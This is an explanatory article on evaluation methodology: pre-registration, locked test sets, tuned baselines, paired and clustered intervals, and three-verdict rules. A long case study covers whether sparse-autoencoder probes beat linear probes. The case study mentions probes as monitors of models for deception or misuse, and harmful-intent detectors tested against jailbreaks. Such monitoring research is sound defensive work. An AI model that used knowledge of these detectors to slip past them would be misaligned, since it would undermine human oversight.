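# Pre-registered held-out evaluations, tuned baselines, and when a negative result may be overturned

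## What the design consists of and how it reaches a verdict

A pre-registered held-out evaluation is a test that researchers plan in writing before they see any results, then run on items that played no part in building what is being tested. In the full design, they also compare the new method with a strong existing one and claim an improvement only when the measured lead is larger than chance would readily produce. AI researchers use the design, or parts of it, to decide whether a new technique beats an old one, whether a model has some ability, and whether a tool helps its users.

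The written plan comes from medicine, where clinical trials have long required registration, and from psychology, which adopted it after many published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites a 2015 Open Science Collaboration project in which 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results but 36% of the replications did, with effects about half as large. The unseen test items come from machine learning. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, proposed combining the two. The practice is still new in AI. NIST, the American standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

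Negative verdicts are hard to interpret. A method can fail a test because it does not work, because the test had too few items, because the researchers used the method badly, or because the competing method was very good. When a later attempt succeeds, readers have to decide whether the new result replaces the old one. A held negative is a verdict that researchers have not shown a claimed ability or gain, and it stands until a new test justifies overturning it.

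In an invented example, a team has a new way of using a language model (a program that produces text after training on very large amounts of it) to repair faulty software. An earlier study of the idea found no gain. The team gathers 400 repair tasks that nobody has used for development. On each task it runs the new method, the standard method with carefully chosen settings, and the standard method with its default settings. The new method solves 252 tasks, while the standard method solves 232 with the chosen settings and 200 with the defaults. The team could therefore report a lead of 13 percentage points or 5, depending on which settings it compares against, and 8 of the 13 points come from leaving the standard method unadjusted. The totals alone are not enough to tell whether the remaining 5 points are a real gain or due to chance in which tasks were selected.

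### The parts and the errors they guard against

A held-out set is a collection of test items that researchers keep out of all training, tuning and choice of method. It guards against overfitting, in which a flexible method fits chance patterns in the data used to build it and then does worse on new data. Hofman and colleagues describe the usual procedure: researchers fit candidate models on a training set, choose among them on a validation set, and score the winner on a test set, which they should use once. Leakage is any route by which test information gets into development. Sometimes test examples end up in the training data. More often the route is harder to see, as when researchers select features on training and test data together, or keep adjusting a model after seeing its test score.

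The full design therefore uses a locked test, a held-out set that researchers open once, under a plan they have already fixed. Researchers are often tempted to open it again. Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students work through a prediction problem. When asked what they would do about a disappointing test score, three of the six described steps that reused the test data.

Language models are harder to test on held-out data because their training text may already contain the test. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, advises evaluators to consider this contamination and suggests keeping questions or answers private. An outside body can also hold the test items. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST has launched a programme that scores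 models on blind data, so that no model is exposed to the items in advance.

The baseline is the simpler or standard method that a new method must beat. A tuned baseline is one whose settings the researchers optimised with as much effort as those of the new method. Without that effort, a comparison can be unfair even if nobody cheats. Hofman and colleagues point out that reported benefits may be inflated because researchers give more attention to their own approach than to competing ones. A held-out set doesn't correct this, because a neglected baseline will lose on fresh items just as it lost on old ones, and the confidence interval around the difference can still be narrow.

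The same problem of effort arises on the other side of the comparison when researchers test what an AI system can do. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training they use to bring out a model's abilities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that poor elicitation can hide those abilities, and that elicitation can also overfit. It asks evaluators who revise their prompts or scoring rules between runs to document what they changed, why, and how the change affected results. A negative result from one hasty prompt is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

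In pre-registration, researchers make a dated, fixed record of the hypothesis, data, comparison, analysis and decision rule before they see the results. This guards against trying several defensible choices and reporting only the one that gives the most pleasing result. Hofman and colleagues give an example from earlier work on predicting how often people will repost a message on social media. If researchers ask whether a message will get at least ten reposts, they can report accuracy close to 100%, because very few messages do. If they ask how many reposts it will get, their model explains about 35% of the variation. Both results use the same data and model specification, and a team free to choose between them afterwards would be under some pressure to publish the first.

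Vaccaro shows how far such freedom extends in experiments on AI models, using a test of anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which made 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some versions showed stronger anchoring than is usual in people, some showed none, and some showed the reverse effect. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that agreed and present their agreement as a robustness check. Vaccaro offers this as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether language models show anchoring.

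### What a plan must fix

Hofman and colleagues divide their template into two phases. In the first, before any training, researchers record the research question, the outcome and how they will measure it, the input variables, how they will construct the training and test data, any filtering or transformation, the measures of success, and the baselines. They then train and validate as freely as they like. In the second phase, before opening the test set, they record the final method, its settings, random seeds and computing budget, whether they have already had access to the test data, any secondary analyses, and every change from the first phase. Having two phases suits machine learning because researchers can't specify a final model before trying a few.

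Vaccaro's template is for experiments with AI models as subjects, and it is stricter about the experimental setup. Researchers give the exact model version, the sampling settings, and the limits on length and retries. They give the prompts word for word, because small changes in wording can shift behaviour. They state how they will treat refusals and malformed answers. If another model grades the answers, they fix its version and prompt too. They also name the statistical test and the decision rule, and disclose how many prompts they tried in pilot work, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis.

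Neither template quite covers the design at issue here. Hofman and colleagues ask which baselines researchers will use, but have no question on how hard they will tune them, and they ask for measures of success without asking what value would count as success. Vaccaro asks for the decision rule and says little about rivals, which is natural for studies of behaviour. Taken together, and with those gaps filled, the templates yield a plan that fixes:

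- the claim, the primary outcome and the exact way of scoring it;
- the source of the test items, the rules for excluding any, and any earlier access to them;
- the versions, prompts, settings, tools and budgets of every system in the comparison;
- the baselines, with the range of settings the team will search and the effort it will spend on each;
- the number of items, the smallest effect the study could detect, and the unit of analysis (task, source, person or training run);
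- the interval or test, and the rule that turns it into a verdict;
- the pilot history, with the number of earlier attempts;
- the line between confirmatory analyses, which test the stated claim, and exploratory ones, which look for new claims.

A plan may include conditional steps. For example, Vaccaro allows a staged design in which the team lengthens the context if pilot accuracy falls below 20%, as long as it writes that rule down beforehand. Researchers may also depart from a plan if they disclose and justify the change. An analysis they choose after seeing the results is post hoc. It can be correct, and it is often the most interesting part of a paper, but its confidence interval no longer has the stated error rate.

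Registration seems worthwhile even when experiments are cheap. Vaccaro quotes an argument by Horton and colleagues (2023) that it makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, and replies that cheap experiments are the reason to register, because expense used to limit how many versions a team could try and now nothing does. It is harder to answer the objection that a team can search widely in private and then register the best version. Vaccaro's remedy is to disclose pilot work, which depends on honesty, although filing a false record is at least riskier than saying nothing. A locked test protects against private search even when a team is dishonest, because a search over old items cannot fit the quirks of items that nobody has seen.

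Registered studies are messier in practice than in templates. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) froze a plan whose launch depended on a hand check of 24 sampled programs. The check failed because 8 of the 24 judgments depended on defects in the test suites. A replacement check also failed when evidence overturned 6 of its 20 labels. Zhang had seen no outcome data at either point. He published both failures and added a rule that future checks could go ahead only if a calculation showed at least an 80% chance of passing when the instrument works.

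Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, deposited hypotheses and analysis code the day before running the experiment, and discovered weeks later that the run script had omitted some of the planned conditions. The deposit let readers see exactly which questions the omission had left unanswered, though it could not prevent the mistake.

### The interval around a paired difference

The repair team ran both methods on the same tasks, so it can compare them task by task. For task i, let dᵢ be 1 if only the new method solves it, −1 if only the tuned baseline solves it, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. For n independent tasks, the formulas in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, then come to this:

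lead: D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

standard error: SE = √[ Σ(dᵢ − D)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

95% interval: D − 1.96 × SE to D + 1.96 × SE

The standard error measures how much the lead would typically vary if the team drew a new sample of tasks. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions, which allows conclusions about skill in general. A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%.

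In the example, both methods solve 192 tasks and both fail on 108. The new method alone solves 60, and the tuned baseline alone solves 40, so the new method leads by 20/400, or 5.0 points. The squared deviations of the per-task differences from their mean sum to 100 − 400 × 0.05² = 99. Dividing by 400 × 399 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0249, or about 2.5 points, and 1.96 times that is 4.9 points. The interval runs from about 0.1 to 9.9, so it barely excludes zero. If the baseline alone had solved one of the new method's 60 tasks instead, the interval would run from about −0.4 to 9.4 and include zero.

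| Comparison | Lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline, 400 tasks, paired | 5.0 | 0.1 to 9.9 |
| Tuned baseline, 400 tasks, pairing ignored | 5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Tuned baseline, same rates on 100 tasks, paired | 5.0 | −4.8 to 14.8 |
| Untuned baseline, 400 tasks, pairing ignored | 13.0 | 6.2 to 19.8 |

Pairing helps because tasks that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If the team treats the two scores as coming from separate samples, this shared variation in difficulty stays in the calculation as noise, and here it is enough to change the verdict. Miller calls the gain in precision "free" because it requires no additional questions. The comparison with the untuned baseline, in the last row of the table, gives by far the most convincing statistics but the least useful information.

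An interval reflects only the sources of error that researchers include in it. When an AI model grades the answers, the score also depends on which model is used and how its instructions are worded. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors in two such applications were 53–70% smaller than ones that allowed for these choices. In Messing's analysis of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two models, the ordinary intervals contained the true value less often as more data were added, because they narrowed around a slightly wrong estimate.

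The 95% rate also applies to only one comparison at a time. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) adjusted a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, for its 36 pairwise comparisons. After the adjustment, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer statistically significant, the largest of them 1.3 points. Chandrahas had only total scores and so could not compare the models question by question. A paired analysis might find some of the three gaps significant. Registering a single primary comparison avoids most of this problem.

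### Power and the smallest detectable effect

Power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. Let V be the variance of the task-by-task differences, a little under 0.25 in the example. Miller's formulas for the smallest effect δ that n tasks can detect with 80% power, and for the number of tasks that a given effect requires, are then:

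δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(V / n)

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 400 tasks the smallest detectable effect is about 7 points, and with 100 tasks it is about 14. If the new method's true lead is 5 points, the 400-task study has only about a 52% chance of detecting it, so the team was somewhat lucky to get a positive result. The 100-task study has about a 17% chance, so it would miss a real 5-point lead about five times out of six, and a reader would be wrong to take any of those misses as proof that the method failed. To reach 80% power for a 5-point lead, the team would need about 780 tasks.

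Adding tasks is the surest remedy. When no more tasks exist, having each model answer the same tasks several times can help. Miller splits V into the variation between tasks and the noise in a model's answers to the same task, and repeated answers reduce only the noise. In one of Miller's worked cases, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. After enough repeats, most of the remaining variation is between tasks, and further answers help very little.

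The team has to choose the effect size before it sees the data, and should base it on what gain would matter in use. Calculating power afterwards from the observed lead is circular, because a small observed lead always produces low power, however large the true lead is.

### Three verdicts

Dhuri's registration allows three verdicts instead of only success or failure, so that failures caused by too little data are kept separate from other failures. Frozen analysis code assigns the verdict from the 95% interval. A hypothesis is supported if the interval excludes the null value in the predicted direction. It is refuted if the interval lies wholly inside an equivalence band, a range around zero, fixed in advance, within which a difference is too small to matter. Any other result is inconclusive. Dhuri also issues no verdict on fewer than 20 observations.

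With a band of 2 points either side of zero, the repair team's 400-task result counts as supported and its 100-task result as inconclusive. Refutation takes many more tasks. Even if the two methods scored exactly the same, the team would need about 2,400 tasks for the whole interval to fit inside the band. With a band of 5 points, fewer than 400 would be enough, but the team would have to defend calling a 4-point gain negligible. Most small studies that fail to show a gain are therefore inconclusive, and a held negative that rests on one should be labeled inconclusive.

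Dhuri's experiment, for example, tested whether a one-page file of rules in a software repository controls the AI coding agents that work there. One hypothesis was that agents would write fewer bugs with the file. Automatic checkers flagged 31 suspicious spots, but all were false alarms, so all 56 matched pairs had zero real bugs both with and without the file. The interval for the difference in bugs therefore runs from 0 to 0, which is in the middle of any band. Dhuri's rule classes this result as inconclusive, which is sensible because a file cannot reduce a number of bugs that is already zero.

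Another hypothesis was that the file would lower the agents' success on hidden tests by no more than five points. This is a non-inferiority claim, which says that one option is not worse than another by more than a stated margin, so the interval must exclude that margin instead of zero. Success fell by 7.7 points, with an interval from 2.6 to 13.4. The file evidently did some harm on these tasks, but the interval includes losses both smaller and larger than five points, so the verdict was inconclusive. Nearly all the loss came from one of the four agents, and without that agent the drop was 1.3 points.

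Zhang's study is an example of using a margin to reach a verdict. Developers often train coding models by rewarding programs that pass a set of tests, but some wrong programs pass too. Zhang trained the same small model on identical tasks with these leaky tests and with much more thorough ones, then compared the results on 292 unseen tasks to see whether the leaky tests had made the model less capable. The plan set a margin of 1.5 points before any pilot data existed. The model trained with the thorough tests scored 0.20 points higher, and the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points. Since 0.75 is below 1.5, Zhang could conclude that the loss from using leaky tests was smaller than the margin.

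Zhang cautions that, with five training runs on each side, the study could not reliably detect true gaps between roughly 0.2 and 1.5 points, so it limits how large the loss could be but does not show that there was none. The 1.5-point margin also looks generous. Training improved the models by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the main set of unseen tasks, so a loss of 1.5 points would have wiped out more than half of the gain and still passed. The measured bound of 0.75 is more informative than the margin. Setting a margin in advance keeps the results from influencing it, but the margin is still a judgment about what matters and can be a poor one.

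The plan should state beforehand how to treat two cases that the three-verdict rule handles badly, which takes only a sentence and avoids arguments later. An interval from 0.5 to 1.5 points excludes zero but also lies inside a 2-point band, so the hypothesis is both supported and refuted. The plain reading is that the gain is real but too small to matter. An interval wholly on the wrong side of zero and beyond the band is strong evidence of harm, but it would count as inconclusive under the general wording.

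### Related items and clustered errors

The formula for the standard error assumes that each task is a fresh draw. Often it is not. Several questions may concern one passage, several tasks may come from one piece of software, or researchers may run the same task three times. A method that does well on one member of such a group tends to do well on the rest, so the group holds less information than its size suggests. Statisticians call the groups clusters. Miller's clustered standard error for a paired comparison first adds up the deviations within each cluster, and then squares the totals:

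SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ over clusters of ( Σ within the cluster of (dᵢ − D) )² ]

If items in a cluster are unrelated, their deviations tend to cancel and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one, but if they move together, the deviations add up and the standard error grows. Suppose the repair team's 400 tasks came from 100 programs, four from each, and the four tasks from a program always gave the same result. The team would then have only 100 independent observations. Its lead would still be 5.0 points, but the interval would run from about −4.8 to 14.8. Real data usually fall between these extremes. Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only a tenth larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

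*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) reports how the correction affected one of its own results. The study compared ways of having AI models review code in which Kwon had planted defects. Each arrangement reviewed each of eight cases three times, for 24 reviews per arrangement. Two passes over the code found the defect in 22 of 24 reviews, and a single pass found it in 14. Treating the 24 reviews as independent, Kwon obtained a p-value of 0.017. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no true effect, and 0.05 is the customary limit.) A comparison with an outside tool, 18 against 9, gave 0.019, so both results were publishable.

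The three repeats of a case, however, mostly agreed with each other: in 21 of the 32 combinations of case and arrangement, the reviewers found the defect every time or never. Kwon therefore redid the analysis with the case as the unit. In the comparison of two passes with one, five cases favoured two passes and three were tied. If each of the five differences were equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. The other p-value rose to 0.109. Neither is low enough to count as significant. A significant result was unlikely with only eight cases, since the sign test that Kwon also ran needs at least six cases favouring one arrangement and none favouring the other. Kwon calculates that a follow-up would need roughly 12 to 25 cases, depending on the size of the effect, and that further repeats of the same eight would not help.

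Kwon registered the comparisons in advance but corrected the method of analysis only after seeing the data. Kwon acknowledges this and reports both sets of p-values. A late change is less suspect when it removes the researcher's own finding than when it creates one, but it is better to settle the unit of analysis beforehand, as Dhuri did. One of Dhuri's hypotheses was that agents would follow the rules less well as a job went on. The ordinary interval for the increase in flagged code ran from 0.11 to 4.93 per 100 lines, which would have counted as support. The interval clustered by repository ran from −0.08 to 4.96. Dhuri had registered the clustered interval as the deciding one, so the verdict was inconclusive.

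Clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters, according to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), and a benchmark whose problems come from two to ten sources has very few. A thousand problems from four textbooks are in some respects a sample of four. The usual remedies, such as resampling whole groups instead of single items, cannot add variety to the test.

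### A candidate rule for reversing a held negative

A team that wants to overturn an earlier negative result needs a new study with its own plan, unseen data, and an explanation of what changed from the failed study and why. Reanalyzing the old data does not qualify, because the team already knows where the failures are. The six conditions below make up a candidate rule. Actual reversals vary widely in how fully they meet these conditions, and whether all six are necessary is an open question.

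1. The new study uses test items that nobody on the team has used for training, tuning or choosing the method.
2. The team fixed the plan, including the decision rule, before it saw any results on those items.
3. The plan states what differs from the failed study and why that difference should matter.
4. The new method beats a baseline that the team tuned with equal effort. Where the claim concerns an ability, the baseline is whatever could pass the test without having the ability.
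5. The 95% interval for the lead lies above zero, with clustered errors if items are related.
6. The team reports how many attempts it and, as far as it can tell, others have made.

The condition about a stated reason, the least statistical of the six, requires the second study to address why the first one failed. A study that failed because it had only 100 tasks needs more tasks, and one that failed because of a clumsy prompt needs better elicitation, chosen on development data. A second attempt that differs in no relevant way is a repeat, so its success should be averaged with the earlier failure instead of replacing it.

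The number of attempts matters because a method with no effect will eventually succeed by chance if it is tested often enough. Each independent study of such a method has a 2.5% chance of producing an interval wholly above zero. The chance of at least one such interval is about 22% after ten studies and about 40% after twenty. Any of these successes could honestly satisfy the first five conditions, so readers can judge how surprising one is only if they know how many other attempts failed.

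A reversal needs more explanation when the earlier negative result was precise. The team's result on 400 tasks does not contradict an earlier study of 100 tasks with an interval from −4.8 to 14.8, because a true lead of 5 points fits both, and the earlier study was too small to detect it. If the earlier study's interval lay inside a 2-point band, however, the two results would conflict, and at least one would probably be wrong unless the stated change in design could account for the gap.

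## Sparse autoencoder probes against tuned linear probes

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) it processes into a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers to detect something about the text, such as whether a user wants help with a crime. The standard probe is linear, which means it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Researchers usually find the weights with logistic regression. Safety researchers like probes because they take little compute to run and could monitor a model for deception or misuse.

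A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that rewrites activations in terms of a large dictionary of learned directions. It approximates the activation vector x of a token as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, and each z is the strength of that direction in the token. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps most of the strengths at zero, so only a few of the many thousands of directions are active at once. Researchers call each dictionary entry a latent. Many latents respond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of living rooms, although training needs no labels.

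Researchers hoped that a probe trained on a few meaningful latents would overfit less than one trained on thousands of raw activations, and so would need fewer examples and work better on unfamiliar text. The counterargument is that reconstruction is imperfect, so the latents carry less information than the activations they came from.

### An optimistic post and its correction

In early work from 2024, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported a small advantage for the autoencoders on one dataset about the misuse of biology. They asked readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

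Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels then tried the idea on more than 60 yes-or-no classification tasks during a two-week research sprint. *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!* compared probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With between 2 and 1,024 training examples, SAE probes beat the best ordinary probe 27% of the time, rising to 35% with fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the training labels flipped, SAE probes won on more than 40% of the datasets, and at higher rates of flipping they won on more than 60%. SAE probes showed no advantage on unfamiliar text or with unbalanced classes. The post concluded that they were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

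A method that wins 27% of the time is useful only if you can predict when it will win, and the post identified the wins from test scores. The researchers had also chosen their autoencoder, the widest available, after comparing how often each one beat the baselines on test data. But in the small-data experiments, they took the best of five baseline methods by test score, which they admitted was cheating in the baselines' favour. In the experiments with flipped labels, where the autoencoders looked strongest, the only baseline was logistic regression, and neither side was tuned much.

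A few months later, Kantamneni and Engels added a correction above the original text of the post. They wrote that their results were now "substantially more negative". SAE probes did not consistently beat the baselines and were not a useful addition to the toolkit after all.

### 113 datasets and four difficult settings

The correction summarised a full paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 datasets, including hard ones such as one for predicting whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. They took activations from the last token of each text at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and repeated the main experiments on a Llama model. The baselines were logistic regression, regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For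 the SAE probes, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes in the training data, and fitted a logistic regression to those alone.

They then simulated a practitioner who has to choose a probe without seeing the test data, in a procedure they named the "quiver of arrows". They trained all the baselines, picked the one with the best validation AUC, and recorded its test AUC. Then they added the SAE probes to the candidates, picked again by validation AUC, and recorded the new test AUC. The difference between the two test AUCs measures how much adding SAE probes changes the result for someone who already has the baselines.

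With plentiful, balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding an option can lower test performance because validation scores are noisy, so a slightly worse probe sometimes scores highest by luck. The researchers had expected little benefit in these easy conditions, so they then tested four settings where a few meaningful latents should help most.

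| Setting | What varied | Comparison | Average result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Candidates with and without SAE probes | No improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Candidates with and without SAE probes | No improvement |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No improvement |
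| Changed text | 8 datasets with, for example, translated prompts | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Worse |

In the last two settings the validation data do not resemble the test data, so the researchers fixed one probe on each side instead of choosing by validation score. In one of the failures on changed text, an SAE latent for detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on French prompts, because it had learned the English words and did not respond to the French ones.

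The study met much of the full standard, with separate test items, tuned baselines and 95% intervals around the average differences. It describes no registered plan and set no equivalence band, so under the three-verdict rule it failed to show an advantage but did not prove that none exists. Some of the datasets are also related (one asks whether a historical figure was male, another whether a historical figure was a politician), so 113 overstates the number of independent observations. The team used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which probably favored the baselines, and shortlisted autoencoders by average test AUC, which probably favored the SAE probes.

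### What an attention probe did to the multi-token advantage

Bricken and colleagues gave their SAE probe information from the whole prompt, whereas the 113-dataset experiments used only the last token. They took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, a step called max-pooling, and did the same to each raw activation for the baseline. This favored the SAE probe. A latent often has a meaning of its own, so its maximum indicates whether a topic came up anywhere in the prompt. The maximum of a single raw activation is much less useful because the activation usually has no such meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that max-pooled raw activations make a poor probe.

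They built a better rival, which they tested on 60 of the datasets. An attention probe learns two lists of weights, q and v, and scores a prompt with token activations x₁, x₂, … as

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

The weights q determine how much each token counts, and the weights v determine how the probe scores it. The probe has only twice as many weights as an ordinary linear probe.

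SAE probes on the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. With max-pooling, they beat last-token baselines on 19.6%, which alone would have seemed to vindicate them. The researchers then added the attention probe to the baselines and chose between pooled and last-token versions for both the SAE probes and the baselines. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7%, so the better baseline removed about 63% of the increase.

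Similarly, ordinary logistic regression revealed both of the dataset problems that had excited them most in the original post. One latent had appeared to detect ungrammatical sentences that CoLA, a well-known grammar dataset, labelled as grammatical. Another had shown that, in a collection of human and ChatGPT writing, the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often. The grammar latent was still considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences.

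### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) ran its own test by training probes for a single task of practical importance, recognising prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. The team published the work as informal research notes because it did not think the work suited a paper.

The training set had 4,046 examples, a mix of harmful and ordinary requests, with another 1,014 for validation. The main test had 3,850 examples from other datasets. It also used jailbreaks (wording meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request) that were absent from training, and harmless prompts that looked harmful. The team expected ordinary linear probes to do at least as well as SAE probes on familiar data. They expected SAE probes to do better on the unfamiliar test set, because a few well-chosen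 latents should leave out accidental patterns.

Instead, linear probes were close to perfect even on the unfamiliar data, and the best single latent did worse. Probes on five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but lost more accuracy than linear probes on the unfamiliar data. The team suspected the problem was that its autoencoders had not been trained on the model's own conversations, so it trained them further on chat data. This helped, but not enough to match the linear probe. Part of the loss came from imperfect reconstruction, since a linear probe on the reconstructed activations also did slightly worse than one on the originals.

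The autoencoders did help the team prepare the data. One of the most predictive latents responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. It removed this and other formatting differences before training either kind of probe. Without that work, the linear probe might have learned the same accidental cues and done worse, so the comparison somewhat understates the value of the autoencoders.

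The team decided to give SAE research lower priority, at least in the short term, and look at other ways of understanding models. It said the probing result was disheartening but would not have been enough on its own to justify the decision. Other groups had reported failures when using SAEs to remove dangerous knowledge from models and to steer their behaviour, and the few successes were mostly in narrow settings. The team still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and did not advise everyone to stop working on them.

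This result and the 113-dataset study should not count as two fully independent failures. They share two authors, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, and both rely mainly on layer 20 of versions of the same Gemma model.

### Objections to the negative results

Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task, although a model may represent one concept most clearly at layer 10 and another at layer 30. Critics pointed out that using a single layer handicaps SAE probes more than ordinary ones. A linear probe can combine hundreds of weak signals when no clear one is present, while a probe on 16 latents depends on a clear one. Defenders of the result accepted that the choice favours ordinary probes somewhat but doubted it made a big difference. The simplest way to settle this would be to choose each probe's layer by validation score.

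Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that the experiments tested the wrong thing. In Marks's view, they tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts, which is a separate question from whether SAEs find the right concepts. Even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better classifiers. A fairer test would have a person inspect the latents and rule out the irrelevant ones.

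A member of the DeepMind team replied that if SAEs are to be justified by their usefulness, they should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. This researcher also cared about the size of the gap and would have been content with an SAE probe that came close. Marks accepted that people who had expected SAEs to give a complete and accurate account of a model had good reason to change their minds.

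Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to Marks's proposal. They asked an AI model to rank eight latents by relevance to the task and dropped the less relevant ones. On two of three tasks, this raised AUC on changed text by 0.024 and 0.052, recovering only a small part of what the probes had lost. Marks's objection still limits the scope of the negative results, which concern classification of a known target and provide little evidence about finding things that nobody knew to look for.

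A better SAE probe might have won. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a study by Gallifant and colleagues in which a heavily modified SAE probe, using all tokens and all latents, beat ordinary probes on safety-related data, though the ordinary probes used only one token. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) compare the two studies and caution against attributing the whole disagreement to weak baselines. That conclusion would require the studies to match in model, data, choice of latents and classifier.

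### Has the verdict held in 2026?

Better SAEs could still have changed the result. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. In 2026, researchers have tested what SAEs learn and proposed new designs.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with three versions in which a key part stayed random. In the first, the directions were random and fixed; in the second, they could move only slightly from their random starting points; and in the third, the rule for when each latent responded was random. The rest of each network trained normally. Each probe used only the single best latent. For one design at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the trained autoencoder reached 72.1% accuracy and the best random version 69.2%.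 Since guessing gives 50%, the random version had about 87% of the trained one's margin over guessing. With more than 70,000 latents to pick from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

The abstract says the random versions match the trained ones, which is too strong for probing. The trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of the 30 comparisons in the appendix. It also scored higher than the best random version in all six combinations of model, layer and design, by between 0.2 and 7.7 points, although only one of those gaps was significant. Each version had only three training runs, so the other five gaps are weak evidence of equality. Training an SAE seems to improve its probes by a few points. The comparison did not include ordinary linear probes, so it doesn't retest the 2025 verdict, but it does show that a respectable SAE probe score is poor evidence that the SAE has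 found the model's real concepts.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial activations from 16,384 known features, so they could check the latents against the truth. They scored detection by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases found, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAEs averaged about 0.88, and logistic regression averaged 0.974. The regression had the advantage of labels for each feature, which the latents lacked, and the data was made of linear directions, which suit a linear probe. But SAEs also assume linear directions, and they still scored lower. This bears on Marks's point about a perfect SAE, because it suggests that current ones are some way from perfect even in favourable conditions.

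*Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, October 2026) posed the most direct challenge. Its autoencoder learns to transform the activations before encoding them, then uses the same set of directions to detect features and to rebuild the input. On SAEBench, a standard benchmark with 36 probing tasks drawn from eight datasets, it beat both raw activations and the existing autoencoders included in the main experiments. On the 113 datasets from 2025, the gains were marginal, and in one comparison, at layer 20, an older design did better.

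Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues nevertheless write that improved SAEs, including their own, have "addressed these objections", meaning the 2025 findings, but their results do not support that. They ran the 113 datasets only in the ordinary setting, without scarce data, noisy labels, imbalance or changed text. They also limited the probes on raw activations to at most 32 coordinates. That is a reasonable way to study how compactly information is stored, but a practitioner would use all the coordinates, as the 2025 baselines did. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that their results on the 113 datasets agree with the earlier finding.

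So far, researchers have not shown that SAE probes consistently outperform well-tuned ordinary probes. Overturning this result convincingly would now require new datasets as well as a better autoencoder. The 113 existing datasets are public, and other developers use them as a benchmark, as in *Beyond SAEs* (2026), so a new design may do well on them partly because of repeated trials on the same data.

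### How to tune both sides fairly

An equal search budget can tune some methods better than others, even though it is the easiest rule to state. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten configurations for every method. Ten values cover logistic regression's single hyperparameter well, but they cover very little of the search space for boosted trees, which had eight hyperparameters to adjust at once. The plan therefore needs to fix the search range and the effort, not just an equal number of tries.

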